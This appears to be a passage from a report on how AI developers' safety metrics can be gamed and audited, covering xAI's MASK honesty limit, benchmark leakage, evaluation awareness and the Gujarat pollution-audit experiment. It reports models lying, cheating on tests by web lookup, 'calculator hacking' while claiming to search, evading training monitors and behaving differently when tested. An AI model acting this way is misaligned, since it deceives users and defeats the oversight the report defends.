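| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
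|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |

All three numbers in each row describe the same model. A developer that allowed ten attempts in last year's test and one in this year's could report that its attack success rate had fallen from 9.6% to 1%, even though only the test had changed.

Real attempts are seldom independent. A model may refuse some requests however often an attacker asks, and comply with others almost every time. In the extreme case, a 1% average could mean that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, so repeating a request wouldn't help the attacker. The formula is therefore no substitute for testing repeated attempts. A developer could make its figures clearer by publishing results for one, ten and 100 attempts on each task.

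xAI reports that Grok 4.20 complied with harmful requests in 1% of cases when users added "jailbreaks", prompts written to defeat a model's training. It doesn't state how many attempts each request received, or whether the rate is a share of attempts or of requests. The test also used single messages, whereas a real attacker can keep the conversation going. Rounding adds to the uncertainty. A printed rate of 0.01 could stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which over 100 independent attempts means a chance of success between 39% and 78%. Even a rate printed as 0.00 could be just under 0.5%. None of this suggests a deliberate choice by xAI, since a team that tests each request once has picked the cheapest method, which also happens to give the lowest figure.

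### Limits set near the measured score

A developer can also choose the limit a score must stay under, without changing how the score is measured. In February 2025, xAI published a draft safety policy with examples of possible limits (xAI, 2025). It suggested a limit of 15% on a test of practical virology, on which expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Grok 4 later scored 55% without safeguards, though the draft may have meant the limit to apply with safeguards in place. The final policy, from August 2025, contained no such limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study by the non-profit SaferAI (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026), notes that Grok 4 had also exceeded the draft's limits on hacking ability.

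xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), as the company called the August policy, did set a limit for honesty. To be deployed, a model had to lie on fewer than half of the MASK questions. The reported rates were as follows.

| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without |
| Grok 4.20 | 27%, on a modified test |

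Three of these models passed by seven percentage points or less. The closest was Grok 4.1, whose results come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically shifts a rate of 49% by about 1.6 points, so a second run could easily have put the model over the limit.

xAI gave no reason in the policy for choosing one half. It published the limit at about the same time as Grok 4's score of 43%. The company may have wanted a limit that it could already meet, or it may have picked a round number to stop honesty from getting much worse, and the published record fits both explanations. Whatever the motive, a limit just above the current score requires no improvement.

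xAI also did not keep to its limit. Within a week of publishing it, the company issued a system card for Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9% according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. According to xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company designed the model for programming tools, where lying under conversational pressure may matter less. But the policy made no exception for such models. The critic's larger complaint was that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of a catastrophe. If so, even a strict limit would have offered little protection. When the post reappeared on the blog AI Lab Watch, the critic added that xAI had not replied.

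The improvement to 27% is hard to interpret. xAI describes the test as a modified version of MASK but prints the same 43% for Grok 4 as before, so it is unclear whether xAI retested the older model. xAI suggests that the new model may simply be better at following instructions. The scoring rule could also matter, because xAI counts a lie only when a model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it. A model that became less consistent about its beliefs would therefore also appear more honest.

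The test and the limit have both changed since. xAI's card for Grok 4.5 lists a test called "MASK-Rectified", and a note dated 17 August 2026 in the Grok 4.6 card records a correction to that model's MASK results. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, has no numerical limit in its passages on loss of control or on deciding which risks are acceptable. April's score of 27% would have met the old limit comfortably, so it gives no reason to think that xAI dropped the limit to avoid a failing result.

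Other developers have loosened their policies by changing the wording. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's policy. The earlier version set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research "substantially", and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The later version kept the word but dropped the example. Vague thresholds let a company keep reporting for longer that it has crossed none.

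According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached agreed danger levels. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, says its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Anthropic published a long explanation when it removed its promise in February 2026, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that developers can revise policies openly. They also accept that some changes may correct badly set limits. Unless developers record their reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change corrects a bad limit or weakens a commitment.

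### Training on the test or against the monitor

Developers train models partly by rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad. If they use the same test for training and measurement, the model may learn to pass the test without learning the behaviour it is meant to measure. Singh and colleagues showed how large this effect can be on a test of answer quality. They trained models on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena, then tested them on ArenaHard, which is drawn from the same source. As Chatbot Arena's share of the training data rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

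This can happen without anyone copying out the answers. Companies whose models appear in the Arena routinely receive users' questions, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. An engineer who adds those questions to the training material may just want the model to handle real requests better. The same thing can happen in safety testing when a team finds a failure, writes training examples that resemble it, and then measures progress with the scenarios that revealed it.

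Training against a monitor creates a similar problem. The number of alerts, like a count of incidents, depends on both the amount of misconduct and the detection share. If the developer penalises the model for every alert, the number of alerts will probably fall, whether the model has stopped misbehaving or has learned to misbehave in ways the monitor misses. The monitor also becomes less useful for catching misconduct later.

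xAI uses a language model to judge how serious a model's bad behaviour is during training, and lowers the reward accordingly. It then reports results from an automated audit in which the new model did better on several measures. Grok 4.20 acted against its user's interests in 14% of the relevant scenarios, for example, compared with 23% for Grok 4. If the training judge and the audit have the same blind spots, part of that gain could be an illusion. xAI does not say how far the two overlap.

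An honest developer can reasonably penalise bad behaviour in training, but it also needs a second test or monitor that plays no part in training. If the measure used in training improves and the reserved one does not, the model has probably learned to score well on the first without becoming safer.

### What ratings of published documents can measure

Several organisations now grade AI developers on what they publish. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 51%, so unrealistic criteria can't fully explain the low scores.

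These scores measure written commitments. Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it promises in public. They also checked whether a policy contained a given element without judging its quality, so a company could get credit for defining a limit too high to matter. For example, xAI scored 21% in the category that covers risk limits, the same as Anthropic and above the median of 17%, although its policy let a model lie on almost half of the MASK questions.

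A rating of promises can also become a target. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with weaker models face less pressure to carry out what they write, though it may instead be that the leaders have something to learn. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

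For the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas. They used evidence on 37 indicators that included test results, reported incidents and replies to a questionnaire. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Expert judgement can catch what a checklist misses. The index criticises xAI because it has no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which makes its limits "effectively non-binding". But the experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so an outsider can't reconstruct a result. A company could also build a safe model without satisfying two of the indicators, which are whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed a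 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence for now.

Both ratings depend on the companies' own accounts. The institute says it can't verify individual claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that merely discloses little. The ratings are useful for comparing what developers have promised and noticing when a promise disappears, but establishing whether a model has become safer requires access to unpublished evidence of the kind METR used when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026.

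### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 two leading developers argued about whether people could game a measure that nobody had yet adopted. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the suggested yardstick came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

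perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in a passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th token based on the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The measure takes little compute, changes smoothly as models improve, and doesn't depend on a human or AI judge.

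Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

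Under such a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is. Scoring badly on purpose is much easier than scoring well. A developer could submit a version tuned to predict text poorly, or argue for test texts that its model finds hard. How a model divides words into tokens also changes the result, unless the rules correct for it.

A company could use reinforcement learning to get around a perplexity limit without deceiving anyone. It could stop improving its model's predictions just short of the limit and use the rest of its computing power to train the model to complete tasks. The model could then become much better at writing software or finding security flaws while its perplexity stayed the same. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar shift, in which a worker paid for only one of several duties moves effort towards that duty. Here the limit would discourage better text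 prediction, so the company would move effort to abilities that perplexity doesn't measure.

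## Which signs of gaming can an auditor find in the figures?

Some gaming leaves a pattern in the records, as it did when English ambulance services altered their response times. An auditor (an outside party that checks an operator's safety claims against evidence) can look for similar patterns in an AI developer's figures. Each pattern can also have an innocent explanation, so it is a reason to investigate but seldom proves gaming.

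### Clustering just inside a limit

Suppose a developer has promised to fix serious security flaws within 30 days. An auditor can count the fixes by how many days they took, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from the deadline, and use the curve to predict the counts near it. If the curve predicts 20 fixes on day 30 and 19 on day 31, but the log shows 45 and 3, there were 25 more fixes than predicted on the last day allowed and 16 fewer on the day after.

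Economists call this bunching. *Searching for Smurfs* (2023), a study of whether money launderers keep payments below the amounts that trigger bank alerts, explains that the method assumes people shift their figures in only one direction and by a limited distance, and that the curve would have been smooth without any shifting.

The second assumption often fails at round numbers. In Colombian public procurement, where contracts above a certain value must go to tender, 28% of contract values are multiples of a million pesos, so spikes appear whether or not officials are avoiding a tender. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) separates the two explanations by comparing public bodies and years with different tender thresholds. A spike caused by the threshold must move with it, unlike one caused by rounding. An auditor could make the same comparison for a developer that has promised some customers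 a 30-day deadline and others 45 days.

An auditor can also compare cases where the incentive is strong with cases where it is weak. In *Density Discontinuity Regression*, Tokdar, Sen and colleagues (2025) studied votes at US companies and found that signs of manipulation around the majority threshold were stronger when an influential adviser to shareholders opposed the proposal and weaker when many analysts followed the company.

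The check can miss gaming when people push results across a threshold in both directions, because the two shifts can cancel out. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) gives the example of one teacher who lifts pupils over a pass mark and another who drops pupils below it.

A real spike just before a deadline may also reflect real work. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, applied bunching methods to the four-hour target in English emergency departments. They found that the target cut affected patients' waits by 21 minutes and their deaths by 14%, although it also distorted medical decisions, leading doctors to treat patients more intensively and admit more of them. To tell a hurried fix from a backdated one, the auditor needs a second record of the same event, such as the date the corrected code went live.

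This check needs many individual records, but AI developers mostly publish summaries. Three of the Grok models scored within seven points of xAI's limit on dishonesty, which may suggest gaming, but there are too few scores to fit a curve.

### Fewer minor reports, as many serious ones

Minor events are easier to leave out of the record than serious ones. If reports of minor events fall sharply while reports of serious ones hold steady, the operator may be reporting fewer of the minor events that occur rather than becoming safer.

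Boone and van Ours (2003), in *Cyclical fluctuations in workplace accidents*, found that reported workplace accidents in OECD countries fell when unemployment was high or rising, but fatal accidents did not follow the business cycle. They concluded that workers report fewer accidents when they are more afraid of losing their jobs. Comparisons between countries can also reveal underreporting. According to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, South Korea's rate of non-fatal injuries was a fifth of the average in 15 EU countries, while its rate of fatal injuries was five times higher. A country with so many workplace deaths is unlikely to have so few smaller injuries, which suggests that many go unreported.

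This check relies on minor and serious events having common causes. At BP's Texas City refinery the causes were different, so the company could reduce falls without making an explosion less likely. The refinery's figures would therefore have triggered the check even if every injury report had been accurate.

Small incident counts are also hard to interpret. If a developer that has averaged four serious incidents a year halves the danger, it will still have four or more in about one year in seven by chance. A count that holds steady for a single year therefore means little.

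The serious count must also be close to complete, and even deaths can be missing from official records. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) found 246 deaths from accidents at work in Norway between 2000 and 2003. The labour inspectorate had 171 of them, although employers must by law report such deaths to it. With AI, auditors should therefore rely mainly on serious incidents that had outside victims or witnesses.

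### Breaks in a series

A figure that drops in the month its definition changes deserves suspicion, especially if the operator chose the new definition. The auditor can check whether the drop is limited to the categories the change affected. A better test is to recount some of the old events under the new rule and some of the new events under the old one. If a developer used to count every attempt by a model to leave its sandbox and now counts only successful ones, counting only the successful ones in last year's log shows how much of the improvement is real. A developer that has kept its logs can do this with little work, so a refusal is a further reason for suspicion.

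Most breaks in a data series have innocent causes. New York hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015, and *Annual Incidence of Hospitalization for Nonfatal Firearm-Related Injuries in New York* warns that the switch may have altered which injuries its count included. A change in reporting can also hide progress. Norway's labour inspectorate suggested that better reporting might partly explain why the country's recorded rate of fatal work accidents did not fall between 2001 and 2014.

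Public attention can produce a similar jump even when the rules stay the same. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* therefore adds Google search trends to its model to help distinguish rising harm from rising interest.

A recount isolates the effect of a new definition, but it can't show which other changes caused any remaining change in the figures. Companies often redefine a metric as part of a wider reform, and the new safeguards and staff that come with it may change the number of events in the same month.

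### Public tests and fresh versions

Once a test has been public for long enough, its questions tend to end up in training data. An auditor can check for this by writing a new version, keeping it private, and comparing scores on the two. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated one such comparison with 89 programming tasks whose requirements or starting code had been slightly altered. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the figures were 83.8% and 68.0%.

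Those tests measured ability. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found larger gaps in safety filters, which screen requests before they reach a model. Young tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

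The comparison assumes that the two versions are equally hard, and Young's probably were not. Many of the new prompts disguised a harmful request as business or academic work, which would make them difficult for any filter. Difficulty can't easily explain the whole result, because one of IBM's filters lost only 6.5 points on the same prompts. But a small gap doesn't guarantee quality, since that IBM filter sometimes wrote harmful content when it should have given a verdict. An auditor can roughly estimate how much harder the new version is by running both versions on several products, including some that predate the public test.

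Direct evidence of copying is stronger than a gap. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes a base model from Baidu (one not yet trained as an assistant) that answered a programming question from a public test and then wrote out the next four in order. It also reproduced their reference solutions and a misspelling of "example". None of this text was in its input. Across 20 tests, marking every leaked question wrong cut the model's average from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among four models. That penalty is harsh, since the model could probably have solved some of those questions anyway.

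The same paper reports weaker evidence about Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model mentioned requirements that appeared only in a test's hidden grading code on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one example, it listed the vocal ranges that the grader would accept for a piece of choral music, though it might have guessed those from general information about choral music.

Some models look up answers on the web during a test. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how the company Scale AI caught models doing this. Their performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked the site that hosted many of the tests. NIST also describes "impossible" versions of tests, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic. A model can pass these only by cheating, so an auditor can count every pass as cheating without checking whether two versions of a test are equally hard.

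An auditor can't tell from a gap or a copied answer who is to blame. A developer may unknowingly collect a test along with other text from the public web, and a model may look up answers against its developer's wishes.

### Test results and behaviour in use

The most direct check is whether a model that did better in tests also behaves better with real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For each type of misbehaviour, they checked whether OpenAI's usual tests had correctly predicted a rise or a fall after a new model's release. Among types whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

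That result reflects poorly on the tests and limits what an auditor can infer from a mismatch. Williams and colleagues do not suggest that anyone had gamed these tests. If ordinary tests get the direction wrong almost half the time, an auditor who treated every mismatch as a sign of gaming would accuse many honest developers. The tests got the direction wrong partly because they used prompts that earlier models had failed on, which are a poor sample of everyday use.

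Williams and colleagues proposed a better comparison. They took real conversations with an older model, replaced its last reply with one from the new model, and counted the misbehaviour. This method correctly predicted the direction of change in 92% of the comparable cases. When they scored all 20 types of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, however, it did no better than assuming that rates would stay the same, mainly because many rates had barely moved. It also badly underestimated one type, "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

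A model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. Another copy of GPT-5.2, asked to sort transcripts, labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, along with 5.38% of real conversations. An auditor can track how often a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this, comparing the model's safety tests with real traffic, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

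*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found in experiments on 37 open models that recognising a test is separate from acting on that recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which only five of 25 models had more than a 1% "compliance gap", which is roughly the difference in how readily a model obeys when it believes it is being observed and when it doesn't. A high rate of test recognition is therefore a reason to compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in use, but it can't replace that comparison.

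In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates also typically varied more within the life of one model than between one model and the next, partly because the company kept adjusting the model's instructions. A comparison based on a single week could therefore favour either model. Outsiders without access to private conversations can run the simulation on public ones, but the results are less accurate. With a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the simulation picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time.

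### Estimating how many events are missing

None of these checks shows how many events a developer has failed to log. Two overlapping lists can give an estimate, by a method that biologists devised for counting fish. Suppose a developer logs 60 events in a year, an outside party logs 40, and 12 appear in both. The developer caught 12 of the outside party's 40, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all events, its 60 entries imply a total of 200:

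estimated total = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different events (60 + 40 − 12), so about 112 are on neither. The estimate is rough because only 12 events appear on both lists. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 120 to 265 for the total number of events, if the assumptions hold.

Gjertsen and colleagues tested the method on workplace deaths in Norway. The labour inspectorate had recorded 171 deaths and the register of causes of death had 141, with 98 appearing in both. From these counts, the method estimates a total of 246. A search of those two registers and two others also found 246. The exact match is partly luck, since pairing the inspectorate with the public compensation register gave an estimate of 265, but both estimates were much closer to the true total than any single register's count.

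*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* uses the method on hospital records and lists the conditions the method requires. The two sources must be independent, define a case in the same way, and cover the same place and period. Every case must be real and equally easy to catch, every match between the sources must be correct, and the population must not change.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. If both parties tend to catch the same events, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. In the example, 100 further events that left no trace in either party's records would raise the true total to 300, but the formula would still give 200. If the parties monitor different activity, say the developer monitors its own staff's use of a model and the outside party monitors the public's, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high. Matching errors matter just as much. If the auditor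 missed 4 of the 12 matches, the estimate would rise to 300.

One party may also pass cases to the other. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) examined this in an attempt to count problem drug users in England from lists of people in treatment, under arrest and on probation. Courts and police refer people to treatment, so many people on two lists had not got onto them independently. Four statistical models, each making different assumptions about these links, fitted the data perfectly and gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. Choosing between them required knowledge of how the agencies worked, because more data of the same kind would not have shown which to believe.

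The equivalent for an AI developer is a tip-off. If 4 of the 12 shared events were in the developer's log only because the outside party had reported them, the auditor should remove them from the log and from the overlap. The estimate then becomes 56 × 40 / 8, or 280. A developer could deliberately exploit this by copying all 40 of the outside party's events into its own log. It would then have 88 entries and an overlap of 40, and the formula would give a total of 88, as if nothing were missing. The auditor therefore needs a dated copy of the developer's log from before the outside party shared its list.

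Two public databases of AI incidents would suit the method poorly. Allmendinger and colleagues note that such databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies, so they will tend to catch the same events. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that its counts reflect who publishes, and its largest block of entries comes from a single research site. Entries are also difficult to match between databases. Mengesha and colleagues found that the OECD's incident monitor can split one event across several entries when news articles about it appear more than a few days apart. A developer's log and a large customer's security records would suit the method better.

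Even a rough estimate can show where reports go missing. *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* applied the method to about 83,000 known injuries and estimated that another 13,500 had gone unreported. The unreported share was 50% higher among people in insecure jobs. An auditor could likewise compare the estimated unreported share across a developer's teams or products.

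### How many flagged operators are gaming?

A check that is usually right can still be wrong about most of the operators it flags. If 10% of 1,000 operators game their figures, a check that catches 80% of them but also flags 10% of the honest ones will flag 80 operators that game their figures and 90 that don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 90 | 810 | 900 |
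| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 flagged operators, about 47%, are gaming. That share depends heavily on how common gaming is. In the studies that Bevan and Hood cited, the rate of gaming ranged from 7% to 33%. At 7%, 38% of flags would be correct, and at 33%, 80% would be.

A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. Of the 170 flagged operators, it would flag 64 that are gaming and 9 that are honest, so 88% of those flagged twice would be gaming. But errors often have a common cause. A new definition of "incident" could produce both a break in the series and a fall in minor reports, which an auditor might mistakenly count as two separate pieces of evidence.

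An auditor who runs many checks and acts on any single flag will wrongly suspect many honest operators. If each of five independent checks wrongly flags about 10% of honest operators, about 41% of them will fail at least one. An auditor can reduce this problem by deciding in advance which checks to run and what result would justify a closer look. The closer look should use a different kind of evidence, such as original logs or interviews, because more statistics from the same figures may repeat the same mistake.

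### A score that rewording can't lower

An auditor may do better to choose a metric that is harder to game. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows how to close one loophole in audits of social media platforms. Under British and EU rules, these platforms are increasingly judged by measures of how much harmful content they recommend.

A platform can present the same harmful content in several ways, such as by changing a video's thumbnail or caption, or by choosing among posts that express the same hatred in different words. Burnat and Davidson call these versions variants and group equivalent ones into classes. The auditor publishes the rules for deciding which variants are equivalent, then uses an automatic detector to score each variant from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The platform passes if the average score of everything it recommends is no higher than a limit,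 here 0.20.

The main example has four harmless items, which score between 0.05 and 0.14, and three harmful items, each in an original and an altered version.

| Harmful item | Original version | Altered version | Both versions after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| H2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| H3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

If the auditor scores each version separately, the platform can recommend only the altered version of H1 and pass with an overall score of 0.15, although everything it shows is harmful. Burnat and Davidson prove that this weakness exists whenever two versions of the same harmful content have different scores.

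One proposed repair gives every variant the highest score in its class of equivalent variants. Switching between equivalent variants then doesn't change the score, so the platform can lower it only by recommending less harmful content. Of all the scoring rules that treat equivalent variants alike and never lower a variant's measured score, this one raises scores the least.

The repair also puts a ceiling on harm. Let H be the share of recommendations that are harmful, M the platform's overall score and α the lowest score that any harmful class has after the repair. Every harmful recommendation adds at least α to the total, so M must be at least α × H, and therefore:

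H ≤ M / α

Here α is 0.85. A platform that meets the limit of 0.20 can make at most 0.20 / 0.85 = 0.235, or 23.5%, of its recommendations harmful. Before the repair, the lowest score of any harmful variant was 0.10, and the same calculation gave a ceiling of 2.0, which is meaningless because a share can't exceed 1.

Burnat and Davidson then calculated what a platform would recommend if it maximized engagement within the limit. All its recommendations were harmful with separate scores, compared with 7.4% after the repair. That share is well under the ceiling because harmless items also score a little and use up part of the limit. A gentler repair, which gives each variant the average score of its class, left 14.6% of recommendations harmful, with a ceiling of 42.1%.

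Mistakes in labelling weaken the guarantee. If a variant that the auditor has labelled harmless may in fact be harmful, the auditor must add an allowance for error, η:

H ≤ M / α + η

With α at 0.90, an error rate of up to 18% for every variant raises the ceiling on expected harm from 0.222 to 0.402. The 18% limit has to hold for each variant, not just on average, because a platform that knew which few variants the auditor had mislabelled could recommend only those.

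Burnat and Davidson invented the items, scores and engagement values for their tests, and found a similar gap in 500 randomly generated examples. One further example took its classes from a public collection of hate speech but still used invented scores. They proved the formula, but whether a real auditor could obtain good values for α and η remains an open question. If the detector misses every version of some harmful content, and that class scores only 0.05, the ceiling becomes 4 and the guarantee is worthless. The analysis also leaves out platforms that create new variants outside the published rules or lobby to change those rules.

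The idea could also apply to chatbot tests, though Burnat and Davidson don't try this. An auditor would group different wordings of the same dangerous request and count the whole group as a failure if the model complied with any of them. This would stop a developer from improving its score by filling the test with wordings its model already refuses.

### Expiry dates for metrics

Any metric may lose its value as developers and models adapt to it. In their essay for Issues in Science and Technology, Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco want oversight bodies to check continually whether each metric still measures what it should. They suggest watching for scores that suddenly reach the top of the scale, leading models that become hard to tell apart, better test results without better outcomes, and test material in training data. They would also give each major evaluation an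 expiry date, after which it would be invalid unless someone had shown that it still worked. They would use several evaluators with different incentives, and those incentives depend partly on who appoints and pays the evaluators.

Scores at the top of the scale and small differences between models are ambiguous signs of gaming, because they would also appear if developers had really solved the safety problem. Either way, the metric no longer distinguishes between models, so an auditor should retire it, but without assuming that anyone gamed it. Gasser and co-authors treat this decay as inevitable, which is plausible for a public test that developers train against but less so for a private test that they rarely see.

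Every change of metric breaks the series. A regulator that received a new test each year could rank this year's models but couldn't say whether they were safer than last year's. Stable measures also make it possible to catch mistakes. Williams and colleagues found their 21-fold error because they had settled on their measurements before the release and repeated them unchanged afterwards.

To help compare scores when a new test replaces an old one, the auditor could run both on the same models for one cycle to see how their scores relate, and could keep a small private set of questions unchanged for longer. Running two tests costs more, and the private questions become less reliable each time a developer's systems see them. Someone other than the developer also has to fix the expiry date in advance, because the developer could otherwise retire a test just before its results turned bad.

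## What access and independence does an auditor need?

An auditor needs to see the relevant evidence and be free to report what it shows. The best experiment on that freedom comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories had to submit an emissions audit every year. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how auditors got their work and pay.

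### The Gujarat experiment

The rules required audit teams to have qualified members and to get a new certificate every two years. They barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, with three visits and laboratory tests, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

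The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically ten days later. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the repeats. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated:

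gap = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings

They averaged the gaps for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. Because the gaps could be positive or negative, an auditor who read one pollutant too low and another too high could still have scored well. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

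Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise measurements at factories under the old rules. Auditors there had reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations too low on average, and 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit. Many of the false readings clustered just under the limit, a pattern that statistical checks can detect. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance.

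Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm reported more truthfully when the factory had no say in its appointment or pay, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new rules, and the dirtiest factories accounted for most of the reduction. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, so those factories had the most to lose from an honest audit.

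Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms only as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a factory could bribe even a well-paid auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor known for leniency would still attract business.

### What carries over to AI

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that experts worry about the evaluators' independence as a result. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission to see confidential material, and hoping to be invited back could make evaluators lenient, much as hoping for another contract did with auditors in Gujarat. Certificates and compulsory rotation did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, so similar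 rules are unlikely to be enough for AI.

Repeat checks would transfer well to AI audits, because a second team doesn't have to redo all the work. If the team rechecks each result with a probability of 20%, an auditor who has falsified ten results has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them will be rechecked.

AI audits differ from Gujarat's pollution audits mainly in measurement. Sulphur dioxide has a standard test, and two competent teams sampling the same chimney should get similar readings. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model would deceive its developer. If a regulator paid AI auditors for agreeing with a second evaluator, it might reward them for missing the same problems. Random assignment would also be harder because few organisations can examine a leading AI developer, whereas Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms.

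The factories presumably cut their emissions because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. An honest audit of an AI developer may change little if nobody is able and willing to act on it.

After Gujarat's reforms, auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its pollution controls properly just for the day. Similarly, an AI model that recognises a test could behave well only while it is being tested.

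### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage et al.) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Mainly whether a particular system has the properties claimed for it |
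| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and takes fewer of the company's statements on trust | Whether the company as a whole is managing its risks |
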